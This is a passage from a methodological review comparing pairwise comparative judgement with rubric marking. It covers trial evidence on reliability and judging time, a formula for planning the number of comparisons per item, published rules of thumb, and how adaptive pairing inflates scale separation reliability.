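The two figures may not be comparable, because the 0.84 is for a scale that pools all the raters' choices, while the 0.30 may describe agreement between single raters. If it does, and all six raters scored every text, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.72 for their average scores, which reduces the gap from 0.54 to 0.12. If the 0.30 already describes pooled scores, the rubric did fail badly. Even then, 12 texts are too few to estimate either coefficient precisely, and raters who have read a text under one method will remember it under the other.

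In *Improving Self-Reflection Assessment Practices*, Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues report the reliability of two pooled rubric scores, which allows a better-matched comparison. They used 22 pieces in which medical students reflected on their clinical experience. Two rubric scores per piece had a reliability of 0.56 and took an estimated 24 minutes. Seven comparisons per piece had an SSR of 0.55 and took 22 minutes, so the two methods were about equally reliable for similar judging time.

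With ten comparisons, which took 28 minutes, the SSR rose to 0.70. By the Spearman-Brown formula, rubric marking would need almost four markers to reach that level, which would take about 44 minutes. But the rubric marking time was only a course administrator's estimate. Only one of the two markers had seen the rest of the student's portfolio, which may have made them disagree more.

A Dutch-language study, *Teksten beoordelen met criterialijsten of via paarsgewijze vergelijking* (Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2017), comes closer to a fair experiment because it assigned judges to the methods at random. Both groups judged the same 35 texts, and the two methods took a similar amount of time to reach a stable rank order.

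Comparison has less encouraging results on short pieces of work. Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, report an average of 94 seconds per comparison and 119 seconds per rubric score, but they needed about nine comparisons per essay for a reliability above 0.80. Since each comparison covers two essays, that comes to about 7 minutes per essay, enough time for three and a half rubric scores. The comparison scores correlated slightly better than the rubric scores with a multiple-choice writing test.

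Comparison was slowest in the Irish chemistry exercise mentioned earlier, in which teachers and students valued different things. In McMahon and Jones's *A comparative judgement approach to teacher assessment*, five teachers made 1,550 comparisons of 154 pupils' write-ups of an experiment. Each comparison took only 33 seconds, but together they took about 14 hours. Two teachers marked the same work with a rubric in about 3 hours combined.

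Much of that difference reflects the decision to collect 20 comparisons per write-up. In three hours, judges could have made about four per write-up, close to the number that matched a single marker on the history answers. But four would probably not have been enough here, because three of the four questions asked for short, objective answers, which markers can score consistently. McMahon and Jones cite agreement between markers as high as 0.99 in science and mathematics exams, which a few comparisons per write-up could not match. They did not have a second person mark the work, so the reliability of their own marking is unknown.

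The table groups the options by trial, listing the one that took the least judge time first. Predictive values, where available, are a safer guide than reliability figures from the same trial.

| Trial | Method | Judge minutes per item | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes and colleagues, history | 4.2 comparisons | 10.5 | – | 0.48 |
| | 5.0 comparisons | 12.5 | – | 0.55 |
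| | One marker | Up to 15, inferred | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| | Two markers | Up to 30, inferred | – | 0.54 |
| | 22.7 comparisons | 57 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Walland and Benton, English | One levels-only marker | 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| | Two levels-only markers | 6.3 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| | 4 comparisons | 7.3 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| | One detailed marker | 8.9 | – | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| | Three levels-only markers | 9.4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
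| | 10 comparisons | 18 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| | 18.7 comparisons | 34 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Coertjens and colleagues, medical reflections | One marker | 12, estimated | 0.39 | – |
| | 7 comparisons | 22 | 0.55 | – |
| | Two markers | 24, estimated | 0.56 | – |
| | 10 comparisons | 28 | 0.70 | – |
| Steedle and Ferrara, essays | One rubric score | 2.0 | – | – |
| | 9 comparisons | 7.1 | Over 0.80 | – |
| McMahon and Jones, chemistry | One marker | 1.2 | – | – |
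| | 20 comparisons | 5.5 | 0.87 | – |
| 12 texts, six raters | Rubric | Equal time | 0.30 | – |
| | Comparisons | Equal time | 0.84 | – |

### Why the trials disagree

Two numbers mostly explain which method is more accurate for the same judge time. The first is how many comparisons per item it takes to match the accuracy of a single mark. The second is how many comparisons per item judges can make in the time it takes to give one mark. Comparison is more accurate when the second number is larger.

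For essays, one mark seems to be worth between three and seven comparisons. In Walland and Benton's trial, ten comparisons matched three levels-only marks, and about five matched one detailed mark. For the history answers, 4.2 comparisons matched one mark. Benton and Gallacher found that 13.4 random comparisons predicted about as well as two marks, or nearly seven comparisons per mark.

How long marking takes depends heavily on the rubric. In the time Walland and Benton's examiners took to give an essay one detailed mark, they could have put it through about five comparisons, so the two methods performed equally well for the same judge time. Marking with levels only was almost three times as fast, which left time for only 1.7 comparisons per essay, though the comparisons were no slower or worse than before. A rubric with many separate criteria makes marking slower. The lawyers who judged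 AI-written work for Yang and colleagues took less than half as long to compare it as to score it against detailed, task-specific criteria.

The length of the work matters because a judge has to read two items for each comparison. Suppose an essay takes 1.5 minutes to read, deciding on a detailed mark takes another 7.5 minutes, and choosing between two essays takes half a minute. One mark then takes 9 minutes and one comparison takes 3.5, or 1.75 per essay, so each essay can appear in about five comparisons in the time it takes to mark it. If the essays were ten times as long and the deciding times stayed the same, a mark would take 22.5 minutes and a comparison 30.5, or about 15 per essay. Each essay could then appear in only about one and a half comparisons in the time of one mark, far too few to replace it. In reality, longer work also takes longer to mark, but the advantage of comparing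 still shrinks as reading takes up more of the total.

In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) tested pairwise comparison on long texts. Nine examiners at a Norwegian university compared 107 law exam papers that already had ordinary grades. In the tax law course, a typical paper was 3,500 to 4,000 words long, and each examiner made 90 comparisons. At a normal reading speed of about 280 words a minute, reading both papers in full for every comparison would have taken each examiner around 40 hours.

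The examiners typically judged quickly, but the scales still had SSRs of 0.85 to 0.89, helped by adaptive pairing. Over 90% of papers received a grade within one grade of their previous one, but fewer than half received the same grade. Experts who reviewed papers on which the methods disagreed found signs that examiners had often rewarded structure and readability over legal analysis when comparing papers.

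Most of the other evidence comes from much shorter pieces of work. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* argues that the focus on short texts in second-language writing research has left it unclear when comparative judgement is most useful.

The number of markers can also determine which method performs better. Comparing pooled pairwise judgements with a single mark partly tests whether several opinions are better than one, and they usually are. In Walland and Benton's trial, using three levels-only markers instead of one raised the predictive value from 0.62 to 0.71. When both methods pool several judges, the result depends more on how much the markers differ in severity.

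The times in the table exclude preparation. Walland and Benton left out training and the checking of markers' work, both of which comparing might reduce. Coertjens and colleagues recommend that future studies count the time for developing a rubric and for setting up comparisons. Comparing can require preparation too. In the Ofqual trial, senior examiners first drew up a diagram of what makes a good answer, and every examiner then attended a day of training on both comparing and ordering. If that day lasted seven hours, training the 12 examiners on the 12-mark question took 84 hours in total, more than the 60 hours they spent comparing.

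The time spent writing a rubric matters less as the batch grows. Twenty hours of writing adds about a minute per item in a batch of 1,000, but an hour per item in a batch of 20.

Finally, some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Reliability can be misleading, as Walland and Benton's trial shows. When examiners ordered essays in packs of ten, with each essay in three packs, the reliability was 0.80, against only 0.38 for four paired comparisons per essay. Yet the packs predicted the students' other essays no better, with a predictive value of 0.58 against 0.61. (The essays in the packs were slightly harder to predict from, since their original exam marks had a predictive value of 0.60, against 0.64 for the paired essays.) A likely reason for the mismatch is that an examiner who misjudges one essay in a pack misplaces it relative to several others at once, and the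 model counts these as separate pieces of evidence.

The trials that most favoured pairwise comparison, such as the one with 12 texts, mostly relied on reliability coefficients. When researchers measured predictive value, pairwise comparison and detailed marking performed about equally well for the same judge time.

### How quickly judges should decide

Pairwise comparison would look much better against rubric marking if judges decided faster. In Walland and Benton's trial, a comparison took 3.65 minutes on average. If the examiners had made equally good choices in 1.9 minutes, ten comparisons per essay would have taken no more time than three levels-only marks.

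No More Marking's *Judging GCSE English* reports much faster judging, with a median of 23 seconds per comparison for teachers judging pupils' writing. The company sells comparative judgement to schools, so it has an interest in making the method look quick. The median is also usually lower than the mean, which determines the total judging time. (For the history answers, the median was 230 seconds and the mean 304.) At 23 seconds per comparison, comparing each essay ten times would take less than 2 minutes per essay, since each comparison covers two essays. But if the essays were about 500 words each, as in Benton and Gallacher's study, a teacher would have to read 2,600 words a minute to finish both, so teachers working at that pace must be reading only parts of them.

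Sampling may be good enough for some purposes. McMahon and Jones cite earlier evidence that slower judges are no more accurate than quick ones, and Walland and Benton's individual results partly support this. Their examiners' median times ranged from 38 seconds to 6.5 minutes per comparison. The two slowest examiners agreed best with the pooled scale, but the two fastest, who typically took less than a minute, also agreed with it better than the average examiner. The examiner they dropped for erratic choices was one of the slower ones, at 5.5 minutes.

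However, agreement with the pooled scale is a weak test, because a fast judge can agree with the others by relying on the features everyone notices first. A quick impression captures much of the quality of a school essay, since spelling, vocabulary and fluency are part of what the exam is meant to reward. Reasoning matters more in a law paper and takes longer to assess.

Instructions also affect the pace. Walland and Benton told examiners that a gut reaction was fine. Holmes and colleagues asked judges to read carefully and avoid snap judgements, and they suggest that looser instructions might have cut judging time. Nobody in these trials randomly assigned judges to decide quickly or slowly and then compared the predictive value of each group's scale, which would be the obvious way to measure the effect of speed.

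### When each method is worth its time

For essay-like work, a short pilot can do much to settle whether to mark or compare. A few judges mark some items and compare others, and both tasks are timed. If a mark takes less than one and a half times as long as a comparison, marking is probably the better use of time, because in the time needed to mark every item once, each item would appear in fewer than three comparisons on average. If a mark takes more than three and a half times as long, comparing is probably better. Most of the detailed rubrics in these trials fell between those limits, where severity and preparation can decide which method is better.

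Rubric marking benefits most from a simple rubric that the judges already know. It also works well when answers are largely right or wrong, items are long, and judges are about equally strict. A large batch helps because it spreads the time spent writing the rubric and training judges over more items. In these conditions, two or three quick scores from different people are likely to work better than either a single detailed mark or pairwise comparisons made in the same time.

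Pairwise comparison is more attractive when nobody has a usable rubric, or when the only available one is slow to apply. It suits short items whose quality is clear on a first reading, and judges whose severity varies a lot or who each see too few items for anyone to estimate their severity. A small batch of unfamiliar work often meets several of these conditions, because a new rubric would take hours to write and the judges would have no practice in applying it consistently.

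## How many comparisons to collect

Anyone who uses comparisons must choose *k*, the number of comparisons per item, before judging starts. A short formula gives the expected reliability from *k* and a guess at how much the items differ in quality.

### Estimating reliability in advance

As with the SSR, reliability is the true variance *V* divided by *V* plus the error variance. If an item appears in *k* comparisons and each adds information *I* on average, its total information is *kI* and its error variance is roughly 1/(*kI*), so

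reliability ≈ V / (V + 1/(kI))

*I* is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs that judges will see. When items are paired at random, the gap between two items' true scores has variance 2*V*. If the true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 2.1 logits and *I* is about 0.15. This is well below the maximum of 0.25 because many pairs are unevenly matched.

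With *V* = 1.5² = 2.25 and ten comparisons per item, the error variance is 1/(10 × 0.15), or 0.67, and the reliability is 2.25/2.92, or 0.77. Twenty comparisons halve the error variance to 0.33 and raise the reliability to 0.87.

If the standard deviation is 1 logit, *V* falls to 1. The items in each pair are closer together, so *I* rises to about 0.18, but this makes up for little of the lost spread. Ten comparisons give a reliability of 0.64, and twenty give 0.78.

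| True standard deviation (logits) | Average information | Reliability at k = 10 | At k = 20 | At k = 40 | k needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 39 |
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 22 |
| 1.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 8 |

The 1.26 row corresponds to a true variance of 1.59, which *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) took as realistic based on data from 135 argumentative texts by secondary-school students.

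These figures are slightly too high. The formula assumes that the other items' scores are known and that every item gets the average amount of information. In a batch with a standard deviation of 1.5, an item 3 logits above the mean is mostly compared with much weaker items, so each comparison provides only about 0.07 units of information. Correcting for both assumptions lowers the 0.77 to roughly 0.73 and the 0.87 to roughly 0.85.

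With very few comparisons, the formula poorly predicts the reliability that software will report. At four per item and a standard deviation of 1.5, more than a quarter of the items will win or lose every comparison, so the data put no limit on how high or low their scores could be. Walland and Benton reported a reliability of 0.87 at 18.7 comparisons per essay. Scaled down from that result, the formula gives 0.78 at ten comparisons, close to their 0.75, but 0.59 at four, where they reported 0.38. Their predictive values fell more slowly than the reported reliability and would fit a true reliability of about 0.59 at four comparisons, so the reported coefficient may understate how reliable the scale was.

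When items vary little in quality, the number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the standard deviation of their quality, which nobody knows yet. A planner who assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 and collects 20 comparisons per item expects a reliability of 0.87, but will get 0.67 if the true standard deviation is 0.7. The planner may not be able to detect the mistake from the reported SSR. When Crompvoets and colleagues simulated 30 items of identical quality, the SSR overstated the true reliability until each item had about 25 comparisons.

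Estimates of *V* from past results tend to be too high. Kinnear and colleagues note that fitted scores usually have a standard deviation between 1.5 and 3.5 logits, but that spread includes error, which the planner has to subtract first. In the 2017 study by Verhavert and colleagues, items averaged 27 comparisons and the SSR averaged 0.80. By the formula, those averages would fit a true standard deviation of only about 0.9 logits. A planner with no pilot data would do better to assume a standard deviation of 1 logit than 1.5.

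Collecting the comparisons in rounds is safer still. After ten per item, the planner can estimate *V* from the results, as in the SSR calculation, then use the formula to see how many more are needed. Crompvoets and colleagues warn that the variance estimate is likely to be too high with fewer than 24 comparisons per item, so the second round should be somewhat larger than the formula suggests.

### From comparisons per item to a workload

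Each comparison counts for two items, so comparing each of *n* items *k* times takes *nk*/2 judgements. For 200 items at 20 comparisons each, that is 2,000 judgements, while judging every possible pair once would take 200 × 199/2, or 19,900. For 1,000 items, the totals are 10,000 and 499,500. With *k* fixed, the number of judgements grows in proportion to the number of items, while the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

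Walland and Benton measured 3.65 minutes per comparison for school essays. At that rate, 2,000 comparisons take about 122 hours, or roughly eight hours each for 15 examiners. If each comparison took an hour, as in OpenAI's test on professional tasks, 2,000 comparisons would take one expert more than a year of working time.

The formula contains no term for the share of possible pairs that judges cover, so a larger batch should not need more comparisons per item. Kinnear and colleagues also recommend a number of comparisons that scales with the number of items, but they call for data from very large batches to test whether their advice holds there.

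Random pairing should still include some constraints. If software drew pairs purely at random, an average of four comparisons per item would leave three or four of 200 items with none. Most systems therefore keep the number of comparisons per item roughly equal, and many also make sure that different judges see each item.

People count comparisons in two ways, and confusing them doubles or halves the workload. Some authors divide the number of judgements by the number of items. Each judgement involves two items, so this gives half the number of comparisons per item. *Compare the marking*, an account of a trial in one secondary school, reports five judgements per script for an essay on Stevenson and eight for a poetry task, which are 10 and 16 comparisons per item in the terms used here. Reliability was 0.70 for the essay and 0.85 for the poetry task. The article attributes the higher reliability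 to the extra judgements, but by the formula they would have raised 0.70 only to about 0.79, so the poetry scripts may also have varied more in quality.

### The published rules

The same ambiguity affects the most recent general advice. The abstract of Kinnear and colleagues' meta-analysis recommends "ten comparisons for every representation", which sounds like *k* = 10. The paper's definitions show that it means ten times as many judgements as items, so each item appears in 20 comparisons. (A later passage, on studies that plan to report split-half reliability, recommends 20 comparisons per item and then explains this as 20 times as many judgements as items, which would be 40.)

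They collected the original decisions from 101 judging sessions in 41 papers and reports, about three-quarters of them on education. They based their guidance on only the 64 sessions known not to have used adaptive pairing. Their target is an SSR of at least 0.8, higher than the usual 0.7. They chose it by splitting each session's judges into two groups and comparing the groups' scores. In 32 of the 35 sessions where one group's SSR was above 0.8, the two groups' scores correlated above 0.7.

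The data support 20 comparisons per item as a reasonable default, but they don't show a distinct change in reliability at that number. Kinnear and colleagues took the cut-off of 20 from earlier advice and sorted the sessions into those with fewer than 20 comparisons per item, those with 20 to 37, and those with more. SSRs rose from group to group, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.051 for both). Across all 64 sessions, the number of comparisons per item explained 28% of the variation in SSR.

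Their fitted line is also much flatter than the formula implies, with a predicted SSR of about 0.83 at ten comparisons per item and 0.85 at twenty. One likely reason is that the line compares different studies. Researchers may collect more comparisons when they expect their items to be hard to separate, which would hide part of the benefit. The line is therefore weak evidence of what doubling the comparisons would do within one study.

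Older advice came mainly from experience. In 2015, Chris Wheadon suggested on No More Marking's blog that five judgements per script were enough, which makes ten comparisons per item because each judgement involves two scripts. Bisson and others suggested twice that in 2016. In 2019, Verhavert and others based a rule on data from 49 education assessments with between 6 and 1,089 items. They found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37.

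The highest recommendation, 41 comparisons per item, serves a different purpose, which is to make sure the SSR can be trusted. Crompvoets and colleagues defined this as the SSR falling no more than 0.10 below the real reliability in 95% of cases. They simulated batches of 20 to 100 items whose true scores they had set, so they could compute the real reliability and compare it with the SSR. The number of comparisons needed varied by batch, and they based their rule on the most demanding one, with 20 items and a true variance of 0.5, which took 41 per item. A margin of 0.05 took 72 and a margin of 0.03 took 112.

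A scale built from fewer than 41 comparisons may therefore still be good. Crompvoets and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the SSR alone could not confirm it. Someone who can check the scale another way, such as by correlating it with an outside measure, has less reason to collect all 41.

| Rule | Comparisons per item | What the number is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Wheadon, 2015 | 10 | A usable scale, from experience |
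| Bisson and others, 2016 | 20 | A usable scale, from experience |
| Verhavert and others, 2019 | 10 to 14 | Reliability of 0.70 |
| | 26 to 37 | Reliability of 0.90 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | 41 | An SSR close to the true reliability |
| Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | An SSR of at least 0.8 |

The recommendations mostly agree when compared at the same target reliability. With the realistic variance of 1.59, the planning formula gives 9 comparisons per item for a reliability of 0.70, 16 for 0.80 and 35 for 0.90. The figures for 0.70 and 0.90 are close to the 2019 rule, and 20 comparisons per item is slightly cautious for 0.80. Kinnear and colleagues describe their advice as more lenient than the 2019 rule, but the stricter half of that rule was meant for a reliability of 0.90.

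For work like school essays, 20 comparisons per item is a sensible starting point for a ranking that people will rely on, and 10 to 12 is enough for a rough one. Collecting more than 40 is rarely worthwhile, because reliability is already about 0.9 by then.

### Spread and judges

These rules assume a typical batch and typical judges. For a narrow batch, such as one AI model's answers to one prompt, a rule based on the work of a whole school year could set the number of comparisons far too low.

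Inconsistent judges also narrow the spread. Suppose a panel of novices is noisy enough to halve every gap on the scale. A batch that had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits with expert judges now has one of 0.75, and reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes about 35 comparisons per item instead of 12. To be worth using, novices would have to cost about a third as much as experts per comparison. In the 2019 meta-analysis, experts and peers were also more likely than novices to reach the point where further comparisons added little.

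When people want different things, even a huge number of comparisons may not be enough. Kinnear and colleagues include sessions in which members of the public tasted samples of cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza. All three had SSRs below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. By the formula, that implies a true standard deviation of at most 0.4 logits. The samples may have tasted very different, but the tasters' preferences conflicted, so the pooled scores ended up close together.

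The number of judges matters separately from the number of comparisons, because a judge with unusual views will apply them in every comparison. In one unpublished study, nine novices produced an SSR of 0.76, but when Kinnear and colleagues randomly split the judges into two groups, the groups' scores typically correlated at only 0.26. More comparisons from the same nine judges would have measured their views more precisely, but wouldn't have shown what other judges thought. Kinnear and colleagues quote earlier advice to use at least ten judges.

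### A full ranking or the best few

Reliability measures how well a scale orders items overall, so even a highly reliable scale can have some items in the wrong place. In a batch of 200 items with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, neighbours near the middle are only about 0.02 logits apart, and the better of the two wins about 50.5% of the time. Judges would have to compare that pair about 30,000 times for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of picking the better item. Collecting enough comparisons to rank 200 similar items exactly is therefore unrealistic, and few purposes require an exact ranking.

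In principle, finding the best item takes fewer comparisons than sorting the whole batch. Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal proved this in 1994 for a simplified case, in which each comparison is right with the same probability, such as two in three, however close the items are. For a fixed overall chance of error, finding the best of *n* items takes a number of comparisons proportional to *n*, while sorting them all takes a number proportional to *n* log *n*. The number of comparisons per item therefore grows with the size of the batch only if we want the whole order.

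A search for the winner can skip most of the items most of the time, because an item's exact position no longer matters once it has clearly lost to a few others. A sort has to settle every position, and more items mean more chances to misplace at least one, so each placement has to be more certain.

In the Bradley–Terry model, close pairs are harder to judge, so the number of comparisons needed depends on the gaps between items. Shah and Wainwright studied this number in 2015 for randomly chosen pairs. Suppose we want the top ten of *n* items, and Δ is the difference between the tenth and eleventh items in their chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. Counting wins will identify the right ten, with high probability, once each item has had a constant multiple of (log *n*)/Δ² comparisons, and no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Halving Δ therefore quadruples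 the number of comparisons needed. A full ranking has to resolve the smallest difference anywhere in the list, while a top ten only has to resolve the difference at the cut-off.

That one difference can still be tiny. In the same batch of 200, the tenth and eleventh items would typically be about 0.07 logits apart, which makes Δ less than one percentage point, so the number of random comparisons needed is impractically large. But mistaking the eleventh-best item for the tenth-best does little harm, so a better target is to find ten items that are all nearly as good as the true top ten, which takes far fewer comparisons.

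The gap at the top is usually wider. The best and second-best of the 200 would typically be about half a logit apart, and around 40 direct comparisons would be enough to identify the better one with 95% confidence. Random pairing makes little use of this gap because it rarely compares the two. It mostly pairs the best item with much weaker ones, and the best item wins about 96% of those comparisons, so each result adds little information.

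A planner who wants only the best few can therefore split the budget. Of 2,000 judgements, the first 1,000 could give all 200 items ten random comparisons each. The best item is very unlikely to fall outside the top 40 at this stage, since it should win nine or ten of its ten. The other 1,000 judgements, spent only on pairs among those 40, would give each of them 50 more. If the planner spread all 2,000 evenly instead, the leading items would get 20 comparisons each, mostly against weak rivals. (Choosing the second round from the results of the first is a simple kind of adaptive pairing.)

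### Comparing two groups

One comparison per item can be enough when nobody needs scores for individual items. For example, a company may only want to know whether its new model writes better answers than its old one, or an exam board whether this year's paper was harder than last year's.

Suppose judges see 300 pairs, each with one answer from the new model and one from the old, and no answer appears twice. If the quality of each model's answers has a standard deviation of 1 logit and the two models' averages are close, the estimated gap between those averages has a standard error of about 0.16 logits. The scores of individual answers would be nearly useless, with a reliability of about 0.15, but averaging 300 scores per model cancels most of the error.

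If we used the same 300 judgements on only 30 answers from each model, with ten comparisons per answer, we would know much more about those 60 answers, but the standard error of the gap between the models would rise to about 0.29. This is because 30 answers are a small sample of what a model can produce. If judging is the main cost and new answers are cheap, it is better to use each judgement on a new pair.

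Exam boards use this principle when they set grade boundaries. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* examines the "simplified pairs" method, in which examiners compare scripts from two different exams and each script normally appears in only one pair. The analysis relates the examiners' choices to the scripts' existing marks, and several hundred pairs are enough to estimate how much harder one exam was than the other. Because the estimate relies on the existing marks, errors in them can carry over into the result.

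## Choosing pairs adaptively, and how that inflates reported reliability

Adaptive comparative judgement wastes fewer comparisons than random pairing because it uses the results so far to pair items that look close in quality. But choosing pairs this way also makes the scale separation reliability (SSR) less trustworthy, because it can come out far too high.

### The e-scape algorithm

The e-scape team first tried comparison by hand. Six judges sat round a table with 20 paper portfolios of known quality. Their ranking correlated 0.89 with the known one, but they kept having to wait for portfolios that someone else was reading. Once the portfolios were on a website, every judge could open any of them at any time, and software could choose the pairs. Kimbell describes how this worked in the 2009 trial of 357 portfolios:

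1. In the first round, the software paired portfolios at random.
2. In the next three rounds, it ran a Swiss tournament, a format from chess in which nobody is knocked out. A portfolio earned a point for each win and then met another with the same number of points. Four rounds sorted the portfolios into five bands, from no wins to four.
3. The software then fitted the statistical model and began looking for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, which keep about 90% of the maximum information.
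4. It refitted the model after every round and chose new pairs from the new scores. It also balanced the number of judgements per portfolio and avoided showing a judge the same pair twice. Judging stopped after 17 rounds.

Later versions used the model after fewer opening rounds. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, report that the number had fallen from six to four in earlier versions, and they used three for 564 geography essays.

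The e-scape pairs were further apart than planned. Each portfolio took part in about 19 comparisons. If every pair had been 0.67 logits apart, the standard error would have been about 0.49 logits, but the reported standard error was 0.67. That implies an average of about 0.12 units of information per comparison, roughly what a gap of 1.9 logits would give. The opening rounds explain some of this. The scale may also have stretched, so that portfolios that were close when the software paired them ended up far apart.

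### What adaptive pairing saves

How much adaptive pairing could save depends on how much the items differ in quality. A comparison between items 0.67 logits apart gives 0.22 units of information in any batch, while the average for random pairs falls as the range of quality in the batch widens.

| True standard deviation (logits) | Average information, random pairs | Comparisons saved by pairing at 0.67 logits |
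|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 6% |
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 33% |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | 46% |
| 3.0 | 0.09 | 60% |

These savings are calculated at the same standard error, and they are optimistic because the software has to find the close pairs before it can use them. They are also largest when the items vary widely in quality, which is when judges need the fewest comparisons anyway. With random pairing, a batch with a standard deviation of 2 logits reaches a reliability of 0.80 after about eight comparisons per item. A batch with a standard deviation of 0.7 logits needs about 39, and adaptive pairing would save only two or three of those.

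A smaller standard error doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020), in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, simulated an algorithm that picks the most informative pair while allowing for uncertainty in the scores. For the same number of comparisons, it gave smaller standard errors than random pairing, but it was only about as reliable and ranked the items about as well.

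Other simulations are more favourable to adaptive pairing. Kimbell summarises work by Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who developed the e-scape software further and simulated sessions with 100 items. When the simulated judges separated the items very clearly, adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing. Rangel-Smith and Lynch modelled expert judges as producing a very wide spread of scores, and we would expect adaptive pairing to save the most rounds when the spread is wide.

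The best rule for choosing pairs also depends on how noisy the judges are. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, found that choosing the pair with the most uncertain result recovered rankings best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, a rule that aimed to separate the scores did better.

Some reported savings from adaptive pairing are relative to an easy benchmark. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment*, a simulation study from AQA, found that adaptive pairing gave similar results to judging every possible pair, with far fewer comparisons. But random pairing also needs far fewer, so this result doesn't show that adaptive pairing is more efficient than random pairing.

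Whitehouse and Pollitt's software also saved reading time by "chaining" pairs. After a judge compared essays A and B, the next pair was B and a new essay, so the judge had only one essay to read. If reading an essay takes 1.5 minutes and choosing takes half a minute, chaining cuts a comparison from 3.5 minutes to 2. This saving doesn't depend on adaptive pairing, since software could chain random pairs too. But a judge's first impression of B carries over into the next decision, while the model treats the two decisions as independent.

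### How lucky wins stretch the scale

Adaptive pairing relies on early scores, which are mostly luck when each item has had only a few comparisons. An item that wins its first few comparisons by chance gets a high score, so the software pairs it with other high-scoring items. The winner of each of these comparisons then gets extra credit for beating a strong rival. Comparing a lucky item with lower-scoring ones would correct its score fastest, but the software avoids those pairs because their expected information is low.

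We can see this with eight items of identical quality, A to H, where a coin toss decides every comparison. Here is one way that three Swiss rounds could go:

| Round | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 (random) | A beats B, C beats D, E beats F, G beats H |
| 2 | Winners: A beats C, E beats G. Losers: B beats D, F beats H |
| 3 | Two wins: A beats E. One win: C beats F, B beats G. No wins: D beats H |

A finishes with three wins; B, C and E with two; D, F and G with one; and H with none. Three Swiss rounds of eight items always leave one item with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none.

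A won every comparison, so the software needs a correction to give it a finite score. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes a common correction, which No More Marking's platform uses. With the default setting, three wins out of three count as 2.7, two as 1.9, one as 1.1 and none as 0.3.

B, C and E all have the same record, so A must have a 90% chance of beating each to score 2.7 out of 3 against them. Those are odds of 9 to 1, or a gap of 2.2 logits. The same gap separates the items with two wins from those with one, and the items with one win from H. The scores are therefore +3.3, +1.1, −1.1 and −3.3, with a standard deviation of 1.9 logits. Under the model, A would beat H at odds of 729 to 1, although the two are identical.

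Now suppose the software ignores the results when it chooses pairs. The same tally of wins could come from these comparisons:

- A beats D, F and G.
- B, C and E all beat H.
- B beats D, C beats F, and E beats G.
- D beats C, F beats E, and G beats B.

A is still 2.2 logits above the items it beat. But in the six comparisons between items with two wins and items with one, each group won three, so the model gives all of these items the same score.

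| Items | Wins | Score after Swiss rounds | Score after random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| B, C, E | 2 | +1.1 | 0 |
| D, F, G | 1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| H | 0 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Each item has the same number of wins and comparisons in both cases. The Swiss scale is wider because A's wins came against items that won their other comparisons.

These results are unusually tidy, and other coin tosses would give different spreads. If the three items that A beat in the Swiss rounds had finished with zero, one and two wins, the standard deviation could have been about 1.4. But the tendency is general. After three rounds, the items that an unbeaten item has beaten average one win each with random pairing and 1.5 with Swiss pairing, so the unbeaten item looks more impressive with Swiss pairing.

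### From a stretched scale to a high SSR

After three rounds, the SSR is about −0.02 for the Swiss scale and −0.8 for the random one, too low to mislead anyone. It becomes misleading in later rounds, when the standard errors shrink faster than the false spread.

Suppose each of our identical items has had 16 coin-toss comparisons, giving a standard error of about 0.5 logits. With random pairing, the scores also have a standard deviation of about 0.5 by chance. The observed variance and the error variance are then both about 0.25, so the SSR is close to 0, as it should be. If adaptive pairing raises the standard deviation to 1.12, the observed variance is 1.25 and the SSR is (1.25 − 0.25)/1.25, or 0.80, even though the items are still identical.

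Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer give the same explanation for the inflation in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*. Adaptive pairing may reduce the standard errors, but it also artificially increases the standard deviation. Since the SSR depends on both, part of its rise is artificial.

The fitted model doesn't show that reliability is inflated. Hamilton and Tawn show that the probability of a full set of results is the chance of each win given the pair, multiplied by the chance that the software chose those pairs given the earlier results. The second part doesn't depend on the true quality scores, so it has no effect on the fit. The same wins and losses give the same scores whether the pairing was random or adaptive, but adaptive pairing changes how often extreme sets of results occur.

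Hamilton and Tawn compare this with a familiar problem in statistics. If we toss a fair coin ten times and record the share of heads, we get 50% on average. If we instead stop at the first head, the share is 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and so on, which averages about 69%. Each share is calculated correctly, but the stopping rule makes high shares more common.

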